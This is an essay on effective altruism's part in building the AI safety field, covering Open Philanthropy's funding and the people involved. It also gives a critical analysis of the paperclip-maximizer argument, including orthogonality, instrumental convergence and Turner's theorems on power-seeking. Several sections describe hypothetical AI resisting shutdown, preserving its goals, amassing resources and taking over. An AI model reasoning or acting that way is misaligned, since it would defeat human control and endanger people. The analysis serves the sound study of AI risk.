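Some critics think this shows that AI was always the real concern. Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued in 2023 that effective altruism had a public face devoted to global poverty and a core that cared about AI and other transhumanist subjects. In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly twenty years, treats effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as a single "EA formation" and regards arguments about who belongs to it as scholastic.

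Others write that the movement took up AI later. Ough writes that its concern was poverty when Ord helped to found it, and Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that the movement took off in the 2010s with a focus on malaria and farm animals, and that AI safety became a major focus more recently. Global health had a clear lead in the 2015 survey of effective altruists, which supports their accounts.

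The two accounts are partly compatible. People who worried about AI were in the movement from its first days, but most of the members and most of the money came to the subject later. The stronger claim, that the focus on poverty was a front for steering donors towards AI, doesn't easily explain why one of GiveWell's founders published a long attack on the main AI charity.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

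In May 2012, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, whose readers included many of the institute's supporters. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

The institute hoped to find a safe goal to give a superintelligence. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if the theory looked right, since a single unnoticed mistake could be fatal. He also questioned why an AI should pursue goals in the world at all. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable program could also be a "tool" that offers plans for people to inspect. He expected programmers to build such tools before they built "agents" that act for themselves.

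His remaining objection to the argument was that the predicted disaster required many separate claims to all be true. For example, if a prediction depends on five independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation, which had few achievements outsiders could check and few endorsements from AI experts. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, conceded much of this. He later worked for Karnofsky, and Coefficient Giving now credits him with focusing on these problems well before the rest of the world.

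By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell's work with Moskovitz and Tuna and had made AI one of its main causes. That September he explained the reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In 2012 he had given a lot of weight to the lack of expert endorsements, because he assumed that some academic field was competent to judge the arguments and had found them weak. He and his staff looked for such a field and couldn't find one. Computer scientists worked on problems they could make progress on now, and hardly any had studied what would happen if AI research as a whole succeeded. Most had never examined the arguments, so their silence was weak evidence that the arguments were wrong.

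Recent progress in AI also made the question more urgent. In May 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't depend on the institute's detailed story about a self-improving agent.

So he became much more convinced of the importance of AI risk than of MIRI's work on it. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was only $500,000, and Open Philanthropy published its reservations about the research alongside it. His idea about tools has held up only partly. The first chatbots that millions of people used answered questions and then waited, much as he had expected, but companies soon turned them into agents because customers preferred having a job done to reading a plan for it.

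A less flattering explanation for Karnofsky's change of mind is that his friends influenced him. Between 2012 and 2016 he became close to people who were warning about AI risk, including Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. These friendships would have exposed him to the best arguments for the view, but may also have made it harder to reject. His point about expert silence doesn't depend on who his friends were, though, and the fact that researchers have since taken up the subject suggests that he was right.

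### The money

A few large grants made up much of Open Philanthropy's early giving to AI work. Coefficient Giving has published totals for recent years covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.6 million | One grant, to start Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | $30 million | One grant, to OpenAI over three years |
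| 2019 | $55 million | One grant, to start a policy institute at Georgetown University |
| 2024 | $168 million | All commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | All commitments |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | All commitments, expected |

In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. That is about $30 million, the size of the OpenAI grant, every three days. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

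The OpenAI grant bought influence as well as research. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with rich backers, and Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from a partnership than from the research it funded. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

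The other early funders were mostly rich individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, has given tens of millions of dollars. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for the FTX Future Fund, which had promised well over $100 million for AI and other causes by the time his exchange collapsed in November 2022.

Governments started later and with less money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the United States gave its own institute $10 million in 2024. Those figures are old, but Coefficient committed nearly three times Britain's initial amount in one month this summer.

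Coefficient's spending is harder to compare with that of companies, because they don't report safety spending consistently and "safety" can mean anything from research on deception to blocking spam. Salaries allow a rough estimate. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, puts starting pay for technical safety researchers at some employers at around $1 million a year, including shares. If the leading companies employ a total of 500 such people, their pay would come to about $500 million a year, before computing costs. The companies may already spend as much as Coefficient, or more.

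Coefficient's rising spending on AI has not come at the expense of global health. In 2024 it sent $87 million to the charities that GiveWell recommends, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), about half of what it committed to AI safety. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, published at the end of November, Reid (2026) announced $3.5 billion on top of this year's $1 billion for GiveWell, for a total of $4.5 billion over three years, or an average of $1.5 billion a year. GiveWell's charities will get more than AI safety unless spending on AI safety grows again.

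Much larger sums may come from the AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion after the company's stock market debut in November. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that, counting a new company fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations, Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a fifth is $300 billion. Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety or when. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and, unlike a foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring.

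This makes the field dependent on the industry it is supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Coefficient funds Redwood and has recommended more than $70 million for it over the next two years. Stan worries that future money for such work will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that even Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

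### The people

In the early years, the field was shorter of trained people than of money. Effective altruists worked to recruit and train more of them. University groups introduced students to the ideas, 80,000 Hours advised them on careers, and fellowships gave them a first research project. MATS, the best known fellowship, grew out of a Stanford student initiative on existential risk and pairs newcomers with established researchers. Unlike ordinary graduate programmes, the movement also offered a group of friends who thought it sensible to leave a good career for a subject that most professors ignored.

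Many of the people who came through this network now have senior jobs. In his essay, MacAskill quotes a list of influential people whom Caleb Parikh, who runs grantmaking funds in the movement, considers "at the very least EA-adjacent". It includes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic; Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, who have led safety teams at Google DeepMind; and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. The test is generous, though. Everyone on the list has posted or commented on the EA Forum at some point, and the list includes Yudkowsky, who was working on AI before the movement began.

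OpenAI had ties to effective altruism on its board as well as its research staff. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

The ties to Anthropic are closer. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first large round of investment, and Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million the following year. Barrabi (2026) points out in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*, a hostile New York Post article, that METR also has its roots in effective altruism. This matters because Dario Amodei wants leading AI companies to give METR's evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

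Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, Scribner reports, even though *Time* magazine found deep links to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it seemed a bit outdated. She is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that year. Dario took the Giving What We Can pledge early on. His co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls a car journey from their student days when, in Pollard's account, they talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", which is very nearly a definition of effective altruism. The Amodeis are entitled to decline the label, and plenty of people share the ideas without joining the movement, but the company's origins are connected to it.

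The movement also reached governments. Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (the Georgetown institute in the table above), had once worked at FHI. He went on to the White House and then to lead the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the American government. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, has paid for fellows to work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is also funding press coverage of AI.

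### Would it have happened anyway?

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than effective altruism. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. His concern is close to what researchers now call alignment. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. The first machine of this kind would be the last invention we need ever make, he argued, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

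For decades, almost nobody followed up these famous scientists' warnings with research. One explanation is that ideas need institutions and salaries, which effective altruists eventually provided. Another is that there was little to study while computers still struggled with basic tasks such as recognising a cat. Burden gives weight to both, describing *Superintelligence* and the rapid advance of neural networks after 2012 as a joint "rallying cry" for talent and funding. The book and the advance came within a couple of years of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

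Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, asked in its 1995 edition what would happen if the field succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 because he had come to think that digital minds might be better at learning than ours. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, changed the direction of his work after seeing what ChatGPT could do. None of them needed the movement to become worried. But Open Philanthropy provided the starting money for Russell's centre at Berkeley and some of it for LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025. It had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which drafted the one-sentence warning about extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2023.

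AI itself would therefore probably have caused widespread alarm in the 2020s, even without effective altruism. The movement most likely provided a head start of several years. When ChatGPT appeared, there were already researchers with relevant experience, groups that knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, and officials who had read the arguments. It is much harder to say how far this has lowered the risk.

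The head start may also have done harm. The same network gave OpenAI $30 million, though OpenAI's other backers had pledged far more, and supplied much of Anthropic's early capital. If competition between the leading companies makes a catastrophe more likely, effective altruists helped create some of the danger they wanted to prevent. Defenders of the investments reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better to have cautious people leading the work. Some effective altruists have never accepted this, and complain that the movement's work on AI safety now functions as a recruitment service for Anthropic.

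### A field that can do without the movement

People no longer need effective altruism to find AI safety, since the field's high salaries and daily news coverage draw them in. MacAskill wrote his October 2025 essay for people who wondered what purpose the movement still served. Some, especially those deeply involved in AI safety, told him that effective altruism was a legacy movement and could fade without much loss. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving.

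He rejects both options. He wants effective altruists to work on problems that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone but that will follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. His examples include whether AI systems can be harmed, whether a small group could use them to seize power, and who should govern space. He suggests that such topics might fill 30% or more of the movement's teaching and occupy 15% of its people for now, rising to 30% or more. The obstacle is that few organisations could hire people for this work yet, which reminds him of work on AI takeover in about 2014.

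MacAskill adds an argument that others have pressed on him. They say that even within AI safety, effective altruists are far more valuable than colleagues without that background, because they look for important problems that nobody else is working on. His evidence is Parikh's list and some examples too sensitive to share, so readers can't check much of it. He also denies having left effective altruism for AI, since in his view he is only doing what its principles recommend in a rapidly changing world.

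Many newcomers seem to skip effective altruism's principles and go straight to AI. University groups were once among the main ways the movement found people to work on AI risk, but MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are now often displacing them on campuses.

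## What does the paperclip thought experiment argue, and does the argument work?

The paperclip maximizer has come to stand for a whole field, but it began as two short passages in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom's six-page conference paper from the summer of 2003. In the first, he wrote that a superintelligence need not share human motives. It could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, he explained how well-meaning programmers might cause this by making a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

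### Who thought of it first?

Yudkowsky had already used the example on 11 March 2003, when he told the Extropians' mailing list that the hostile AIs he had in mind would lack every quality under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing and didn't explain them. Bostrom's conference opened in Germany on 28 July, and his paper was on his website by 5 August, so Yudkowsky's message came more than four months earlier.

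That doesn't settle who had the idea. People write conference papers months before they present them. Bostrom was still working on his in 2003, because he cites a work of Yudkowsky's from that year, but the text gives little other evidence of when he wrote it. He cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody with the paperclips. The two men had been corresponding for years, so either could have come up with the example in an unrecorded conversation.

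In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky who came up with the thought experiment. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, adding that it could be Bostrom. He remembers sending an earlier and fuller message to a mailing list, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* page has credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky.

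### A goal nobody chose

Neither man wrote the version most people know, in which somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it obeys too well. In Bostrom's version, the programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and he doesn't say what they were trying to achieve. But he warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, so readers naturally took the story to be about badly chosen wishes.

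Yudkowsky told Harris that he meant something else, a reply to people who thought humanity shouldn't stand in the way of smarter beings because whatever those beings created would be worthwhile. He feared a superintelligence with a "randomly rolled" goal, which it could best achieve by making tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. In this story, people try to give the machine a sensible goal and fail. They never ask for paperclips, and he thinks researchers at Google are far too clever to do so. Paperclips stand for anything that would still look worthless to someone with very broad sympathies. LessWrong renamed its page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* to make this clearer.

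Researchers call the first kind of mistake an outer alignment failure and the second an inner one. In an outer failure, people specify the wrong goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. In an inner failure, the goal used in training may be good, but the machine acquires a different one that produced the same behaviour during training. Nate Soares gave an example from evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it leads us to eat Oreos and Doritos.

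The two failures need different remedies. Russell's machine might have worked as intended if its instructions had included keeping patients healthy. Better instructions wouldn't fix an inner failure, because the machine isn't pursuing the goal it was given.

### The argument in steps

Both versions of the story rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could have a goal that is worthless to people. This is the orthogonality thesis.
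2. People might build a superintelligence with such a goal, either by specifying the wrong one or by failing to control which one it acquires.
3. Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. The machine is capable enough to get those means even when people try to stop it.
5. It therefore takes what people need in order to live, or gets rid of them because they might interfere.

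Malice doesn't come into it. "You are made of atoms it can use for something else," as Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, puts it.

The story illustrates steps 1 and 3 well. Nobody thinks paperclips have some hidden value, so the machine's goal is clearly worthless. Paperclips are also harmless, which makes it striking that a machine could try to use the whole planet to make more of them. But the story assumes steps 2 and 4. It begins with a machine that already has the goal and ends with one that nobody can stop, so it doesn't show how likely either of these is.

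### Could something so clever want something so pointless?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky once disagreed about whether a superintelligence would become moral on its own. In December 1998 Bostrom wrote on a mailing list that he was not at all certain it would, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He suggested building strong moral drives into such machines. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought that if something really was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence would work that out for itself, and programmers who imposed their own guesses would only get in its way. He later changed his mind and became the best-known defender of the opposite view.

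Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named that view the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He intended the thesis only as a claim about which minds are possible, and noted that it doesn't imply that we could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked.

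Yudkowsky's best argument for orthogonality is another thought experiment, in which a being from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips. We would keep growing food, research better methods and defend the factories from attack. So intelligence can evidently serve this goal, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

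The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would do so because it misunderstood a request. He regards balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means as part of intelligence. This is a good objection to the factory version of the story. Language models already interpret requests sensibly most of the time, and Thorstad reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds. But the objection doesn't apply to a machine that understands what people want and pursues a different goal.

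On SL4, another mailing list, Keith Henson suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to report covers, which hold papers together better, and eventually to magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in an email headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, asked what that could matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". A machine can decide that its goal is silly only if it has some standard for judging goals. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, it has no reason to reject the goal of making them.

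The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and that neither sense supports both of its claims. The prediction that machines will outdo us at everything and escape our control relies on a broad sense, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal relies on a narrow sense, meaning only skill at finding means to an end.

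Bostrom's own writing partly supports this. In 2003 he defined a superintelligence as something that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom", and wrote that it could easily surpass us in moral thinking. On the next page he wrote that it might want only paperclips, which is odd given that definition. By 2012 he had settled on the narrow sense of intelligence, which he defined as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrowed an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

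The narrow sense seems to be enough for the argument. A machine needs to predict and plan to outwit an army or design a virus, but it doesn't need wisdom about which goals are worth having. In his reply to a numbered version of Yudkowsky's case, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

However, orthogonality is a modest claim. Yudkowsky accepts that people's values can change as they get smarter, and says only that a paperclip maximizer is a different kind of mind. If he is right, both kinds are possible, but we can't infer from orthogonality which kind companies will build.

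### Why a paperclip maker would want to survive

The argument's other thesis comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In 2008 he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would by default have reasons to pursue certain subgoals, which he called "basic AI drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give amassing resources and acquiring more computing power as examples. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a similar case, in which a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

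Bostrom's list from 2012 has five items:

- **Survival.** A machine that no longer exists can't make paperclips. In Russell's version, you can't bring the coffee if you're dead.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If its makers change the goal to staples, there will be fewer paperclips.
- **Better thinking.** A smarter machine can find more efficient ways to make them.
- **Better technology.** It can get more paperclips out of a tonne of steel.
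- **Resources.** It can also get more steel.

Each item has exceptions, and Bostrom gives many of them himself. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might not try to get smarter if it can easily ask an expert. If rivals have already claimed everything within reach, trying to expand may be wasted effort.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador object that people who fear machines confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans and other social animals evolved to compete for status, mates and food. Machines have no such history, so they have no reason to want to take over unless someone builds that desire in.

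LeCun and Zador are probably right about the desire to dominate, but the argument doesn't depend on that desire. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people who fill in a tax return feel no urge to, but do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. *Instrumental Convergence*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with drivers, who are heading for many different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

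### Three goals in four

An agent can want to stay on because of goals that have nothing to do with survival. Suppose that its operators are about to switch it off. If it lets them, it stays off for good. If it stays on, it can choose one of three lasting outcomes, such as making paperclips, planting trees or playing chess. If each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 3 in 4 chance that it can get its favourite only by staying on. With 99 outcomes to choose from while it is on, the chance rises to 99 in 100.

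In 2019 Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved something more general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each. An optimal agent always acts so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

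Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while being on with three outcomes available has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

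Averages like these depend on which goals one includes, so the theorems don't rely on random goals. Instead, they cover every way of reshuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If the four outcomes in the small example are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign these numbers. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run and for any one lasting state, at least as many reshufflings favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. An agent that has been switched off can't go anywhere else afterwards, so for most reshufflings the best policy avoids being switched off.

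They illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player round a maze. They keep the maze and the ghosts but drop the usual scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one screen for ever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore the best strategy under most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the points in the real game.

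The theorems guarantee a majority but don't establish how large it is. Turner and colleagues suspected that more complicated environments would make it larger, as happens in the small example when there are 99 outcomes, but left this for later work. They considered only optimal agents that can fully observe a finite world, and acknowledged that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. A later chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to systems that learn.

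### Real goals don't come out of a hat

Companies don't choose an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that some reshufflings are more likely than others.

This can change the answer. Suppose training gives an agent the intended goal, which includes switching off when asked, 95% of the time and a random goal otherwise. If three outcomes are available besides switching off, the chance that its goal favors staying on is 5% × 3/4 = 3.75%. With 99 such outcomes, the chance is just under 5%. Adding outcomes barely changes the result, which depends mostly on how reliably training produces the intended goal, which the theorems don't measure. A 5% failure rate would still be alarming for a machine that could take over the world.

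Thorstad makes the related point that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Most reshufflings of a loving parent's preferences would put something else ahead of the child's safety, but nobody concludes that parents are likely to abandon their children. The number of such reshufflings should worry us only if we have some reason to think the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

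He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. His example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has 300 states, the agent in the small example has 303 possible favourite states, 300 of them in Dreamland. By the same reasoning that led us to expect the agent to resist being switched off, we should now expect it to go to Dreamland and leave the world alone. Thorstad says Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then we could solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then it isn't clear why counting states should have told us anything about being switched off.

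One could also reply that an AI that stayed in the real world could count sheep there whenever it liked, so its options would include everything in Dreamland and much more. Thorstad's example avoids this reply by making each choice permanent. So the objection weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't show that giving up control leaves an agent with as many options as keeping it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests convergence by considering an agent that has random desires and follows standard decision theory. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later on. Preserving desires is on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no bias towards anything else on it, and concludes that the result supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

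Critics have replied that none of Gallow's models include actions resembling those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, so the lack of bias towards them isn't surprising. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow asked anyone who disliked the random desires to say which spread of desires they would use instead. That is a fair request, because people who claim that most goals lead to a search for power should say what they are counting. Similarly, Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means for one thing to "promote" a goal.

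Turner has since raised a more basic doubt. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, a 2022 essay, argues that trained systems don't generally optimise reward. Programmers use reward to adjust a system during training, much as a dog trainer uses biscuits, and the system may end up with habits or aims that have little to do with getting more reward. If so, a theorem about agents that maximise reward may not describe the systems that companies train. This doesn't make those systems safe, since Yudkowsky's version of the story also starts from the idea that training can produce a goal other than the one in the reward.

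### Would anybody build a machine with one goal?

A machine that cares only about paperclips can look like a straw man, because real agents want many things. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody would deliberately build one. His paperclip maximizer is an idealised agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips, counting how long each one lasts. In 2012, Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to put into a machine than human values. This made sense when people expected programmers to write the goal down, but today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody knows how to give them one simple goal and nothing else.

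A machine with several goals could still be dangerous. If its goals involve paperclips, trees and chess games, each one gives it a use for the Earth. A goal that gave enough weight to people's welfare would protect them. Thorstad notes that an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is technically misaligned but not worrying. The danger comes from a machine that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to other things that they outweigh this concern.

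A more promising suggestion is to give the machine a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom replied in a footnote that this might not be enough. After making them, the machine could recount them in case it had made a mistake, and then check its counting equipment. Each check would raise the probability of success by a little less than the one before. But if nothing in the machine's goal counts against more checking, it has no reason to stop, and will always have a use for more resources.

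The conclusion depends on that "if". Suppose that after one count there is a one in a thousand chance of an error, that each further count makes an error a thousand times less likely, and that each count lowers the machine's score by one hundred-thousandth of what success adds. The second count is worth making, because it removes nearly all of a one in a thousand risk. The third could remove a risk of only one in a million, which is worth less than the score it would lose, so the machine stops. A small built-in penalty for using resources would therefore prevent the disaster, provided that designers could build it in reliably, which brings us back to step 2.

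### How much power would it want?

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals achieve them. The second is that such agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying", and the paperclip story requires the third.

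Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries. Nearly all countries want power, but a country may not want to obliterate every rival, if only because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of convergence against Gallow, concedes that direction without magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

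The theorems don't close this gap. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but said they didn't yet understand when seeking power would take power away from others. In their sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might include helping people. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

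These replies work best for agents like us, who have some concern for others and live among rivals of similar strength. The paperclip maximizer has no such concern and no such rivals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may often predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. A paperclip maker might get more power from a steel mill and a chess player from a computer. But he finds the thesis more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controls everything has both the mill and the computer, so we can tell that it is in a better position without knowing its goals.

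This makes step 4 more important than it first appears. Overwhelming capability lets the machine carry out its plan and also makes the plan attractive to agents with many different goals. Bostrom supported this step by supposing that an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days and then have no rivals. By 2018 Yudkowsky thought an AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had once expected. He had seen the program AlphaZero teach itself to play board games at a superhuman level without redesigning itself. According to LessWrong's page on the squiggle maximizer, an AI of more ordinary ability might also manage a takeover in a heavily automated society by using some narrow trick. These are all forecasts about technology, and the story offers no evidence for them.

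Orthogonality holds up as a claim about which minds are possible, and convergence as a claim about which means are useful. Convergence is also a rough guide to what an agent would do if it had ambitious goals, little concern for people and a realistic chance of total control. The claim that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to destroy us doesn't hold up in that general form. Steps 2 and 4 could still be true despite the objections, but the thought experiment doesn't make them likely.

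People who worry about AI don't have to defend the paperclip example either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad targets, doesn't mention an AI with a single goal. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, and that humanity will eventually lose control altogether, which would be an existential catastrophe. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence for the claims about misaligned systems can now come from experiments on AI models.

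## Do today's AI systems behave like the paperclip maximizer?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can check the paperclip story directly. But the story implies several things about how a misaligned AI would act, and researchers can look for these in the systems that companies have already built:

1. It follows its goal to the letter, even where this defeats the purpose behind the goal.
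2. It tries to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help with the goal.
3. It doesn't care what else it damages.
4. It has one stable goal and works towards it consistently.

A system could do some of these things and not others. For example, a careless system with no lasting aims would cause damage without trying to stay switched on.

### Learning from people, then from reward

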